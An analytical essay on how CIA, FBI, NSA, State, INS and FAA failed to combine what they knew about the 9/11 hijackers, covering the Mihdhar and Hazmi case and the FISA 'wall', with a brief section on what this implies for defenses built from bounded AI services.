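# Intelligence integration failures before the September 11 attacks, and what they imply for defenses built from bounded AI services

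## The agencies, the plot and the question

Before September 11, 2001, officers in several US government agencies had information about the men preparing the attacks, but nobody put it together and acted on it. The episode has become the standard example of a failure of intelligence integration, in which a government has useful information but cannot use it because different people hold the parts. How much the parts would have shown together is open to dispute. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002) states in its first finding that none of the information gave the time, place or specific nature of the attacks, but that some of it was clearly relevant, especially in combination.

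The attackers belonged to al Qaeda, which Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan. Its members had already bombed two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998 and the warship USS Cole in October 2000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had helped plan an earlier plot to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific, was the main planner of the new operation. Mohamed Atta, who had researched American flight schools online from Hamburg, led it in the field. The principal hijackers entered the United States between January 2000 and April 2001, and the supporting hijackers followed between April and June 2001. Nineteen men seized four airliners on the morning of September 11. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in southwestern Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

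### Six agencies and a director

*Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes how each part of the government handled terrorism up to the morning of the attacks. Six agencies had some contact with the hijackers or with information about them.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worked abroad. When Congress created it in 1947, it denied the agency any police or internal security powers, partly because the FBI lobbied for the domestic field and partly out of fear of an American Gestapo. CIA officers in foreign stations recruited spies and ran covert operations, while analysts in Washington wrote papers for policymakers. The agency's Counterterrorist Center (CTC), dating from the mid-1980s, brought officers and analysts together, borrowed staff from the FBI and elsewhere, and included the unit that followed al Qaeda. Most of the CTC's chiefs came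 from the clandestine service and looked to it for guidance, so the center's analysts mainly supported operations. They did less all-source analysis, which combines intercepts, spies' reports and police files to work out what an enemy is doing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications and broke codes. Its intercepts were often the first warning in a terrorism case. The law forbade it to target people inside the United States without a warrant, and the rules required its staff to pass any sign of terrorism at home to the FBI, which could apply for a warrant. NSA officials never sought warrants to collect communications between people in the United States and foreign countries. They thought this was the FBI's job, and they did not want to appear to be spying on Americans.

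Within the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had sole responsibility for gathering intelligence on terrorism, alongside its work on ordinary federal crime. It had 56 field offices, whose heads largely chose their own priorities. Agents built careers on arrests and convictions, and long intelligence investigations produced few of either. In 2000 the Bureau still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. One office led each major investigation. New York led the one on bin Laden, so most of what the FBI knew about al Qaeda was held there, and other offices had little reason to work on a case for which they would get no credit. Agents wrote up their interviews, but nobody condensed the write-ups into reports that colleagues elsewhere could find, and an analyst's access to a file often depended on knowing the right person.

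The State Department's consular officers issued visas at embassies and consulates abroad. In the early 1990s officials discovered that Omar Abdel Rahman, an extremist cleric later convicted over plots in New York, had entered and left the United States almost at will. The department then automated its watchlist, the list of people whom consular and border officers should stop or report. Its terrorist portion, called TIPOFF, held about 60,000 names by 2001. The list was useful only if people reliably sent names to it, and CIA staff had to send the names of suspects whom the agency's officers came across abroad.

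Travelers then met the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which had about 4,500 inspectors at ports of entry and 9,000 Border Patrol agents. Congress and the White House cared mostly about illegal crossings from Mexico. The service had one agent for every 13.25 miles of the Canadian border. Its inspectors checked arriving passengers against the watchlist, and by 1998 they had turned away 97 suspected terrorists because of it. Yet inspectors told the 9/11 Commission they had not known that the people they were checking for included terrorists.

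Congress had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the job of both regulating and promoting civil aviation. The FAA wrote the security rules, and airlines and airports carried them out. Its 40-person intelligence unit received a great deal of material from the FBI and the CIA, but little of it concerned terrorists inside the United States. The FAA's own "no-fly" list had 12 names. The longtime head of its civil aviation security division testified that he first heard of TIPOFF at a Commission hearing in January 2004. Flight crews were trained to cooperate with hijackers, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to bargain. The checkpoint guide that airlines used allowed knives with blades under four inches.

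The CIA and the NSA thus dealt mainly with foreign matters, while the FBI, the INS and the FAA dealt mainly with domestic ones. The State Department did both, since its consuls worked abroad and decided who could enter the country. This divide came from law as well as habit. In 1998 President Clinton put Richard Clarke, a White House official, in charge of coordinating counterterrorism across it, but Clarke could only advise on budgets and help draft guidelines, and the agencies kept their separate responsibilities.

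The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), George Tenet from 1997, ran the CIA and nominally headed the "intelligence community", a loose group of some fifteen agencies and parts of agencies that did not include the INS or the FAA. Outside the CIA, the DCI lacked the three authorities that the 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* (2004) calls critical for any chief executive: control of the money, the power to hire and fire senior managers, and the power to set common standards for information systems and staff. Defense Department agencies accounted for about 80 percent of intelligence spending, and their money went through the secretary of defense.

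The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* describes a memorandum that Tenet wrote in December 1998, four months after the embassy bombings. It declared "We are at war" and asked that the CIA and the rest of the intelligence community spare neither people nor resources. A deputy faxed it to the heads of the major agencies, but very little changed. The director of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it was meant for everyone else.

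Weak authority is only part of the explanation, though. The *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), from the CIA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that in the five years before the attacks Tenet had used his power to move money between agencies six times, but never for a program against bin Laden. Congress has since split the job and created a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, but in 2001 the DCI was the only person whose title covered the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence side of the FBI.

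### Who investigated, and what they could see

Four official inquiries examined this subject. Senator Bob Graham and Representative Porter Goss, who chaired the two congressional intelligence committees, agreed on a joint investigation in the last week of September 2001. According to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight* (2022), they decided to hire a separate team of investigators to keep the work bipartisan and spare their regular staff. The Joint Inquiry, announced in February 2002, examined what the intelligence agencies had known and how they had dealt with one another and with the rest of government. Its staff went through 500,000 pages of documents, according to Privacy SOS, a campaign site. The committees approved the report in December 2002. The agencies under examination then decided how much the public could read, and the version released in July 2003 has whole pages blank.

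The 9/11 Commission, which had ten members and was chaired by Thomas Kean, reported in July 2004 and had the widest scope. It examined diplomacy, the military, Congress, the White House, borders and aviation as well as intelligence, and it heard from Presidents Clinton and Bush. One member, Jamie Gorelick, was in an awkward position because the Commission had to judge the effects of the Justice Department's procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors, and she had overseen the group that wrote them when she was deputy attorney general in 1995.

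The two inspectors general had narrower scopes but went into more detail. FBI director Robert Mueller asked for the Justice Department's review after Coleen Rowley, a lawyer in the FBI's Minneapolis office, sent him a 13-page letter in May 2002 about how headquarters had handled a case there. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) concentrates on the FBI. Its staff finished in 2004, but a pending trial delayed the full unclassified text until 2006. The CIA's inspector general had an even narrower task. The congressional committees wanted to know whether any CIA employee deserved an award or should be held accountable for a failure, so his team kept to the points that the Joint Inquiry had raised about the CIA. They did not systematically interview people at other agencies and drew no conclusions about them.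 A redacted summary became public in 2007.

The scope of each investigation affects how far to trust its account of whether information known to CIA officers reached the FBI. The CIA's inspector general mainly examined the agency sending the information, and the Justice Department's inspector general mainly examined the one receiving it. Only the Joint Inquiry and the Commission were charged with examining the whole path, and they had far more else to cover.

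### Four failures, and a warning about dots

The 9/11 Commission sorted what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination was that leaders knew of the danger but did not grasp its size. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001, and even Clarke, warning his superiors a week before the attacks, wrote of hundreds of dead, not thousands. Policy failed because the government knew how to prosecute individuals and punish hostile states, and al Qaeda was neither. The failure of capabilities was that the government tried to meet a new enemy with the institutions of the late Cold War, the weakest of which were domestic. The failures of management were in both running particular cases and setting priorities across the government. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests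 and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team.

The integration failures fall mostly under management and partly under imagination, since people rarely recognize pieces of a plot they cannot picture. They are largely separate from the failures of policy and capabilities. Even if the government had pooled its information perfectly, it would still have had to decide what to do about al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan.

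The Commission also listed ten "operational opportunities" between January 2000 and August 2001, when someone might have disrupted the plot but did not. All ten concern the CIA or the FBI. None is attributed to the NSA, the State Department, the INS or the FAA, although the same chapter also criticizes the NSA and the FAA.

In its closing chapter, the 9/11 Commission objected that commentators' labels for such episodes, including "information sharing" and "connecting the dots", describe "the symptoms, not the disease". The underlying problem, it said, was that nobody was firmly in charge of any of the cases. Later in the chapter, however, the Commission called resistance to sharing information the biggest impediment to all-source analysis, which is needed to connect the dots. It therefore seems to have treated the failure to share information as both a symptom and a cause. I think these passages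 are consistent if integration involves more than a single act.

Integration means combining pieces of information that different people hold, working out what they mean together, and getting someone to act on it. It has four steps: asking and telling, permission, recognition, and ownership. Suppose a pipe is leaking inside the wall of an apartment building. The second-floor tenant has a damp patch, the third-floor tenant's water bill has doubled, and the caretaker remembers that a builder drilled into that wall in the spring.

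- **Asking and telling.** One of the three has to ask, or another has to volunteer what they know. Neighbors who barely speak may do neither.
- **Permission.** The water company may refuse to discuss one customer's bill with another. Or the caretaker may wrongly believe that he must keep the tenants' affairs to himself, which stops the information just as well.
- **Recognition.** Somebody who has all three facts must see a leak in them, and not a rainy month, a few long showers and an irrelevant memory.
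- **Ownership.** Somebody must call the plumber. If the tenants suppose that the landlord will do it, and the landlord supposes that the caretaker has, the wall rots while everybody is fully informed.

The 9/11 Commission's summary of the missed chances closely fits this division. Officials failed to share information, sometimes by oversight and sometimes because they misunderstood the law. They also did not pool their analysis or launch effective operations.

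A step can depend on later steps as well as earlier ones. A tenant who already suspects a leak will ask about water bills, and one who suspects nothing will not, so a failure of recognition can look from outside like a failure to ask. The intelligence agencies' "need to know" rule had this flaw. An officer had to show a need for a piece of information before receiving it, and the 9/11 Commission pointed out that this assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need what.

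A chain of four steps is also hard to repair by fixing one step at a time. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66 percent of the time, and making one step perfect would raise that only to 73 percent. These figures are invented, but they give a reason to be wary of any reform that improves only information sharing.

### Where AI comes in

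A bounded AI service is an AI system that delivers a set result for a set task with limited resources and time, unlike an AI agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. This definition follows the one on LessWrong, a discussion forum. One service might translate a batch of intercepted messages and another might compare visa photographs with passport records, and each would stop when its task was done. Drexler (2019) proposed the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own aims.

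If a defense consists of services like these, nobody has the task of combining their results unless someone assigns it. An engineer could build another service to combine them, but people would still have to decide what it may read, tell it what to look for, and answer for what happens after it reports. These are again questions of permission, recognition and ownership. Government agencies are the usual candidates for this work, but in 2001 they were organized much like a set of bounded services. NSA analysts answered requests, border inspectors checked names against a list, and FBI agents solved the cases their office had opened, and many of them did these tasks well.

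A translation program has no career to protect, as FBI agents did, and no reputation to worry about, as NSA officials did. A machine can also read every cable, which an overworked officer in the CTC could not. These differences might fix some of the four steps, most plausibly the first. If others remained unfixed, the defense would still depend on whether institutions could carry them out.

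## Asking and telling: how two hijackers were found and lost in 2000

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five men who seized American Airlines Flight 77 and crashed it into the Pentagon. They had gone to fight in Bosnia in 1995, trained in Afghanistan and sworn loyalty to bin Laden. In January 2000, twenty months before the attacks, the CIA had them under surveillance in Malaysia. A week later they were in Los Angeles and nobody was watching them. Most of what went wrong in between happened at the first step of integration, asking and telling. Finding these men took no great insight, because nearly every fact that an official needed was in some American file by the spring of 2000. But the people who had the facts did not send them to those who could have used them, who did not ask for them either.

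### Three first names

From the fall of 1998, NSA analysts focused on a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East with ties to al Qaeda. In early 1999 they reviewed intercepts connected with it, some of which involved Nawaf al Hazmi, under his full name, and a man called Khaled, who the NSA now believes was Mihdhar. The analysts reported none of this to other agencies. The Joint Inquiry's *The Attacks of September 11, 2001* explains that they did not know who the men were and that the conversations fell below the NSA's reporting threshold, which varied with each analyst's judgment of the subject, place and content. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the inquiry that the material was unexceptional, except that it tied Hazmi's name to al Qaeda.

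Another organization, which the published text does not identify, obtained the same or similar communications at about that time and reported them to the NSA in writing. NSA staff normally read such reports and forwarded those that met another agency's needs. They did not forward this one, for reasons nobody could establish, and did not notice it in their own databases until early 2002, during the Joint Inquiry.

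In late 1999 new intercepts pointed to a trip to Kuala Lumpur, planned for early January, by several men from "an operational cadre". The NSA had three first names, Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, and its analysts guessed correctly that Salem was Nawaf's younger brother. This time they reported what they had, and both the CIA and the FBI received it. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), a CIA desk officer saw a connection with the 1998 embassy bombings and suspected "something more nefarious".

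The new intelligence therefore reached the people who needed it, but the old intelligence stayed in the NSA's database, where a search would have turned up Nawaf's surname and his friendship with Khalid. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* record that nobody at CIA headquarters or in the field ran such a search or asked the NSA to run one. The NSA saw itself as a service for agencies such as the CIA, and its staff did not think researching the three men was their job. The Commission found that they would respond energetically to any request but waited for one.

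That is slightly unfair to the NSA. On January 10 the CTC sent it details of the Kuala Lumpur meeting, and a few days later NSA staff searched their databases for Khaled. They kept the search active until May but found nothing. Neither inquiry mentions a similar search for Nawaf, though the databases contained his surname.

### Mihdhar's passport and the unsent message

The CIA identified Khalid within days. As he traveled from Yemen through Dubai, officers obtained a photocopy of his passport, which gave his full name, passport number and birth details. It also showed a US visa, valid until April 2000, that the American consulate in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, had issued in April 1999. Officers confirmed the visa with the consulate before the Kuala Lumpur meeting began on January 5.

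A 1998 presidential directive required the CIA to send terrorists' names and aliases promptly to the State Department, the INS and the FBI, so that border officers could watch for them and the FBI could find any already in the country. The CTC had reissued guidance on the importance of watchlisting weeks earlier, in December 1999. Tenet later testified that his officers had all the detail they needed to put Mihdhar on the watchlist, but that they "remained focused on the surveillance operation and did not do so." The 9/11 Commission listed this failure first among ten missed opportunities.

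An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit tried to send the visa information to colleagues at FBI headquarters, but a CIA desk officer told him not to. Several hours later, the same desk officer wrote a cable, sent only to CIA recipients, stating that the FBI already had the visa documents. She later admitted to investigators that she had not shared them herself and could not say who had told her that somebody else had. The 9/11 Commission found nobody who claimed to have shared them, and documents from the time contradict the cable. The Joint Inquiry found no record of the visa at FBI headquarters.

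The false cable may have done more lasting harm than the unsent message. A CIA officer who read that the FBI had the visa would see no reason to send it again. More than two years later, a CTC supervisor still cited such a cable in testimony to the Joint Inquiry, though the CIA could not confirm that anyone at the FBI had received anything.

The FBI did know something about Mihdhar. Its director, Louis Freeh, heard about the gathering in Kuala Lumpur. While the meeting was going on, a CIA employee at the FBI's operations center, whose job was to deal with communication problems between the two agencies, briefed two FBI agents on Mihdhar. He e-mailed a CIA colleague that he had told the agents this was still an intelligence operation and that the CIA would bring in the FBI as soon as something concrete pointed to a crime or to a known FBI case. Neither his e-mail nor the message that one of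 the agents then sent to FBI headquarters mentions the visa, and neither he nor the agents remember discussing it.

By the FBI's account, as the 9/11 Commission relates it, the CIA had the lead and would tell the FBI if a domestic angle arose. There already was one, because the CIA had confirmed the US visa before the meeting started. The FBI relied on CIA officers to notice a domestic angle, but the officer briefing FBI agents was looking for signs of a crime, and the visa wasn't one.

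FBI agents could also have asked whether Mihdhar was able to enter the United States, and there is no record that they did. The Joint Inquiry's *CIA/FBI Failures in Regard to Two of the September 11 Hijackers*, which reproduces a chart by Senator Carl Levin, lists failures by both agencies in this period. The first FBI failure listed is that the bureau heard of the Malaysia meeting on January 5 and did not watchlist Mihdhar. The Justice Department OIG's *Two September 11 Hijackers* reports the FBI's position that it learned in late August 2001 that the men were al Qaeda operatives who had traveled to the United States. The FBI may well be right about when it learned of the travel, but the NSA's report and the CIA briefings had given it considerable reason to suspect the al Qaeda connection in January 2000.

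### Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Los Angeles

The men met in an apartment belonging to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian chemist. Watchers photographed them, and the pictures went to CIA headquarters. Nobody learned what they discussed, but Tenet said their behavior was "consistent with clandestine activity". He later described one of them, known as Khallad, as the most important person there, though nobody had identified him at the time. Khallad went on to plan the bombing of the USS Cole.

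On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and Khallad suddenly flew to Bangkok, sitting side by side. The surveillance teams recognized only Mihdhar. Soon afterward the CIA learned that one of his companions had the surname Alhazmi, but did not yet know that he was Nawaf. For the other it had only "Salahsae", part of Khallad's alias. CIA officers in Bangkok learned of the flight too late to meet the plane, and the three men disappeared into the city.

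CIA headquarters did not understand this for some time. On January 12 the head of the al Qaeda unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, four days after the men had left. On January 13 officers in Bangkok reported that they had lost the men. On January 14 the unit head told his superiors that officers were still tracking the suspects, who had now gone to several countries. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles the next day.

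The two inquiries disagree about how hard anyone looked. According to the Joint Inquiry, the CIA spent six weeks trying to find Mihdhar in Thailand, although an officer testified that they had been "unable to mobilize what we needed to mobilize". The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone tried to track the men after they disappeared in Bangkok. Cables may have asked for a search that nobody carried out. In February the CIA also turned down a foreign government's offer to become involved, saying it was still investigating what Mihdhar was up to.

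Neither inquiry found that anyone was looking for the men in the United States. Officers had asked the Thai authorities to put the names on their watchlist and report if the men left the country. Mihdhar's passport made the United States one of the obvious places he might go next, yet nobody put him on the American watchlist or alerted the INS or the FBI. The Commission lists the lack of any plan for following the men from one country to the next as the second missed opportunity.

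### The March cable

In February, CIA officers in Kuala Lumpur pressed their colleagues in Bangkok for news of the three travelers. On March 5, the Bangkok officers replied that one of them, now identified by his full name, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles on United Airlines on January 15. Thai officials had presumably noted his departure that day, and the Commission could not explain why the news took seven weeks to arrive. The cable did not mention Mihdhar, who had been on the same plane, and nobody at the CIA considered that two men who had flown to Thailand together might have left together.

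The cable was marked "Action Required: None, FYI". The next day another CIA station, which had received a copy, cabled the bin Laden unit that it had read the message "with interest", in particular that a member of the group had gone to the United States after Kuala Lumpur. Still, nobody watchlisted Hazmi or told the FBI, which the Commission lists as the third missed opportunity. The headquarters employee directly responsible for tracking the people at the meeting does not remember either message.

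Tenet told the Joint Inquiry that nobody read the cable in March. He presumably meant nobody in the CTC, since the other station had read it and written to headquarters about it. The CIA's inspector general later found that some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel between January and March 2000. These readers worked at headquarters and overseas, and included staff on loan from the FBI and the NSA. Some of the cables were less revealing than others, and the count does not show how many people read the one from Bangkok. Still, dozens of people saw the travel information, which does not fit well with the idea of a single overlooked message. The information had no effect because it was sent as background, and nobody had asked its readers to do anything.

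### A year under their own names

After about two weeks in Los Angeles, the two men moved to San Diego, where they lived openly until they separated. They rented an apartment, opened a bank account with $9,900, bought a car and obtained California driver's licenses. The 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* notes that they used their true names and that the telephone directory listed Hazmi. They had come to learn to fly, and one pilot thought they were joking when they asked to start on jets. Neither learned the English that flight training required, and by the end of May they had given up.

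In San Diego, the two hijackers had many contacts with a long-time FBI counterterrorism informant. The FBI's San Diego office had received no information about either man, so nobody there asked the informant to find out about them. The informant denied knowing of the plot. The Joint Inquiry could not test this denial because the administration and the FBI objected to an interview and refused to serve the committees' subpoena.

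During the same months, the NSA was again analyzing communications between Khaled and the suspected facility in the Middle East. It reported some of them to the FBI and the CIA, but others did not meet its reporting threshold. The FBI later determined, from telephone billing records obtained after the attacks, that Khaled had been in the United States at the time. The published version redacts the surrounding lines, so it does not show whether NSA analysts could have known this in 2000.

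Mihdhar left on June 10, bored with San Diego and wanting to see his newborn child in Yemen. On July 12 Hazmi applied to the INS to extend his stay and gave the address of the San Diego apartment. In December he moved to Arizona with Hani Hanjour, who would pilot Flight 77. Nobody in the government tried to find any of them until the Cole investigation revived interest in Khallad in January 2001.

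### Push and pull

Officials usually call it "push" when the holder of a fact sends it unasked and "pull" when the user asks for it. Neither happens when the holder does not realize that someone elsewhere would want the fact and the user suspects nothing that would lead them to ask. The table sorts the main facts of 2000 by who had them and what would have gotten them shared.

| Fact | Who held it | Who needed it | What would have moved it |
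|---|---|---|---|
| "Nawaf" was Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid | NSA, in intercepts from early 1999 that it had not reported | The CIA's al Qaeda unit | Pull: a CIA request for a search on "Nawaf" |
| Mihdhar had a US visa | CIA, from the first days of January; State, in Jeddah | State's watchlist staff, the INS and the FBI, along with the CIA's suspicions | Push: a watchlist nomination, and the message that the FBI agent tried to send |
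| Nawaf and Salem al Hazmi had US visas | State, in Jeddah, since April 1999 | CIA and FBI | Pull: a check with State on the surname, which the CIA had by January 9 |
| Three suspects were on their way to Bangkok | CIA officers in Kuala Lumpur, January 8 | CIA officers in Bangkok | Push: an alert to the whole region before the men moved |
| Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on January 15 | Thai officials, presumably from that day; CIA, from March 5 | FBI, INS and State | Pull: an earlier question to the Thais. Push: a copy of the March cable to the FBI |
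| Mihdhar entered the United States on the same day | INS | CIA and FBI | Pull: a check of arrival records |
| Hazmi had a San Diego address | INS, from July; the telephone directory | FBI | Push: the two names to the FBI, and from there to its San Diego office |

Mihdhar's visa is the simplest case, because the CIA already had both the suspicion and the visa information and only had to pass them on. The officers who failed to pass on information each judged it by the needs of their own job, and not all of them were careless. NSA analysts compared the 1999 intercepts with their reporting threshold. The CIA employee at the FBI asked whether there was any sign of a crime. The Bangkok station reported Hazmi's flight in answer to a question from Kuala Lumpur, and marked the report as needing no action.

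Hazmi's case was harder because the CIA suspected him but the State Department held his visa record. The 9/11 Commission found that a few questions would have connected the suspicion to the visa. A request to the NSA would have produced Nawaf's surname. An officer could then have asked the State Department, whose staff would promptly have found that Hazmi also had a US visa, issued by the same consulate as Mihdhar's and on almost the same day. Salem was Nawaf's brother and shared his surname, so the intelligence agencies would then have had the full names of three future hijackers.

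Hayden maintained that if the NSA had handled everything perfectly, its only new contribution at the time of the meeting would have been the surname Alhazmi. This is a fair defense of the NSA, especially since the CIA had the name from the Bangkok flight by January 9 and could have gone to the State Department without the NSA's help. But Hayden underrated the surname, which was valuable mainly because it allowed someone to search other agencies' records.

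Officers did ask other offices for help. They asked the Jeddah consulate about Mihdhar's visa, and they got the NSA's permission to share its report with foreign intelligence services. Kuala Lumpur asked Bangkok for news and eventually got it. These requests all served the officers' existing task of following suspects around Southeast Asia. Nobody had the task of working out whether the suspects might come to the United States. When an analyst in the CTC pursued that question in August 2001, an INS representative at the center supplied Mihdhar's dates of entry and departure.

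In principle, push and pull are backups for each other, because a user can ask for information that its holder forgets to send. In 2000 both failed because hardly anyone on either side was thinking about where the men would go next. A second channel adds much less protection when both channels depend on someone thinking of the same thing.

### Mistake or decision

The official inquiries attributed most of this to error and overload. The CIA had just been through the millennium alert, a frantic effort to stop attacks around New Year's Day 2000. Tenet called it probably the most difficult operational environment the agency had ever faced. He told the Joint Inquiry that the watchlisting of the two men "slipped through", and blamed weak training and an inconsistent understanding of when to add a name to the list. The head of the al Qaeda unit acknowledged to the 9/11 Commission that his overworked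 staff had perhaps suffered a letdown after the alert.

Some former officials think the CIA kept the information from the FBI on purpose. Clarke, then at the White House, argued in an interview released in 2011 that senior CIA officials must have decided to do so, and suggested they had hoped to recruit the two men as sources inside al Qaeda. Tenet and two former CTC officials publicly rejected this. Mark Rossini, another FBI agent who worked in the bin Laden unit, has said that a CIA colleague told him the matter was not the FBI's business.

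Their best evidence is the unsent message. Overwork can explain why nobody read a cable, but it poorly explains an instruction not to send information that an agent was ready to pass on. The false cable a few hours later is also hard to explain, because nobody has identified where the desk officer got the idea that the FBI had the visa. The CTC had also issued its reminder about watchlisting only weeks earlier.

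Clarke's theory that the CIA hid Mihdhar in order to recruit him was an inference, the only explanation that made sense to him, and he produced no document or witness to support it. The CIA briefed two FBI agents on Mihdhar's activities in the same week that it was supposedly hiding him, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep him secret. Officers who hoped to recruit two al Qaeda members in California would surely also have wanted to know where they were living, but neither inquiry found any sign that the CIA was following them there. Some of the failures, such as the NSA mislaying a report in its own databases, had no conceivable motive.

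None of this is conclusive, because the investigators relied on the CIA's files and the memories of people who had reason to forget, and a closely guarded operation might have left few traces in either. The CTC's chief testified that "We were in the business of providing information to the FBI, not withholding it", but he was talking about the Cole investigation a year later, and even there the Joint Inquiry found no sign that an important identification had reached the FBI promptly.

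The claim that the CIA withheld the information on purpose combines two claims with very unequal support. The evidence that someone at the CIA deliberately stopped the FBI agent from sending the visa information is about as strong as any in the case. The claim that the agency hid two terrorists in order to use them is unproven and, on the public evidence, unlikely. CIA officers may instead have regarded the case as theirs and meant to tell the FBI when it became an FBI matter, but never did so after the trail was lost and the staff were exhausted. The CIA employee's e-mail from January 2000 describes an arrangement of this sort. He added that the second FBI agent had agreed it was "a fine approach" and had expressed thanks for being kept informed.

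## Permission: the wall and how it was misread

No law stopped the CIA from telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. By 2001, people inside the FBI were also holding back information about him because they believed the law required it. The legal barrier to sharing information, which officials called "the wall", had a basis in an act of Congress and in court rulings, but its strictest parts came from lawyers and agents who read the rules as tighter than they were.

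### Two kinds of warrant

The FBI could investigate a suspected terrorist in two ways. In a criminal investigation, agents collected evidence for a trial. Before tapping a telephone or searching a house, they had to show a judge probable cause that they would find evidence of a crime. In an intelligence investigation, agents tried to learn what a foreign government or organization was doing, and they could start before anyone had committed a crime.

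For many years the attorney general could authorize wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents without asking a court. That arrangement lost credibility in the 1970s, when congressional committees revealed that the FBI had run a covert program against domestic organizations and dissidents from 1956 to 1971. The Bureau had also authorized unlawful wiretaps and spied on people its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to discredit, notably Martin Luther King Jr. According to the 9/11 Commission, the share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI fell from 84 percent to 37 percent.

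Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up a special court to approve such surveillance. The FBI had to show the court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or someone acting for one, and a senior official had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. The FBI did not have to show that it would find evidence of a crime.

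That left a possible loophole, because agents without enough evidence for a criminal warrant might get a FISA warrant instead and give what they found to a prosecutor. Courts guarded against this with the "primary purpose" test, which comes from a 1980 appeals ruling, *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*, about surveillance the government had carried out without a warrant before FISA existed. The judges held that the government could do without a warrant only while it was acting primarily to gather foreign intelligence, and that it needed an ordinary warrant once it was mainly building a prosecution. Other courts then applied the same test to FISA, and the Justice Department adopted it during the 1980s. In practice, prosecutors could hear about an intelligence investigation and give advice, but could not run it.

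### The procedures and the practice

For more than a decade the FBI and prosecutors managed this with informal understandings. Then in February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA employee, for espionage. Agents had consulted prosecutors many times while they had him under FISA surveillance. This alarmed Richard Scruggs, who headed the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (OIPR), the Justice Department office that took the FBI's applications to the FISA court. If a judge ruled that the government had misused the warrants, Ames might escape conviction. Scruggs proposed requiring agents to get OIPR's permission before speaking to prosecutors. In a memorandum he recommended a "Chinese Wall" between the attorneys and investigators on the intelligence side and those on the criminal side. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no earlier use of the word "wall"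 for this separation.

The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected, and Attorney General Janet Reno rejected his main proposal in the procedures she issued in July 1995. The procedures required the FBI and OIPR to notify the Criminal Division whenever the facts reasonably indicated that someone had committed, was committing or might commit a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could then advise agents on how to preserve the option of prosecution, but could not tell them how to operate or expand FISA surveillance, and had to avoid even appearing to direct the case. The procedures gave OIPR notice of these conversations and, in FISA cases, a chance to take part. They did not restrict what FBI agents could tell each other.

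According to the 9/11 Commission, officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. OIPR took on the gatekeeper's role that Reno had declined to give it, arguing that the chief judge of the FISA court shared its concerns. The FBI could reach the court only through OIPR, which threatened to stop presenting the Bureau's warrant requests unless it controlled what information went to prosecutors. The Bureau's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper".

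Sometime between 1995 and 1997 the FBI also began to separate its criminal agents from its intelligence agents. When a criminal and an intelligence investigation ran side by side, a screener read the intelligence and decided what to "pass over the wall" to the criminal team. Field agents came to believe they could never share FISA material with colleagues on criminal cases. Later, many believed they could not share any intelligence with them, even intelligence collected without FISA.

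Senior officials knew about the problem. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that agents were not sharing information as the procedures intended. The 2000 review reported that in any case where agents even hoped for a FISA warrant, the FBI and OIPR treated the Criminal Division as "radioactive". Reno's staff prepared two memoranda on the problem in late 2000, but she signed neither because the offices could not agree on what advice prosecutors could give. On August 6, 2001, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson reminded everyone that telling the Criminal Division about possible crimes was mandatory, but he did not resolve the disagreement about advice.

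By then the agents had a better reason to be afraid. In 2000 and 2001 the FISA court learned of errors in about 100 of the government's applications. In many of them, the government had misdescribed the wall, telling the court that separate teams in the FBI's New York office handled the criminal and intelligence sides of certain cases when the agents had been working on both. The court then required everyone who read FISA material to sign a statement acknowledging that they needed its approval to share any with criminal investigators. It also refused further applications sworn by one FBI supervisor, and the Justice Department opened a misconduct investigation, which did not clear the staff until 2003. Meanwhile, employees at headquarters called the statement "a contempt letter" and feared for their jobs.

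The wall that agents faced in 2001 was therefore partly new. For years New York had been less strict than the FBI told the court it was, and headquarters became very strict once the court found out. The new requirements arrived two months after the bombing of the USS Cole, and the FBI had to put several analysts on that investigation just to track the signed statements.

### Other people's secrets

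Officials also had to follow the ordinary rules for classified information, which had nothing to do with prosecutors. Under one of these, "originator control", an office that receives a marked report may not pass it on without the consent of the agency that wrote it. The rule protects spies and interception methods, and the leaks after the government later widened access to its secrets show that the risk was real. But originator control shares the flaw of the "need to know" rule, since the agency that wrote a report often cannot tell who will need it.

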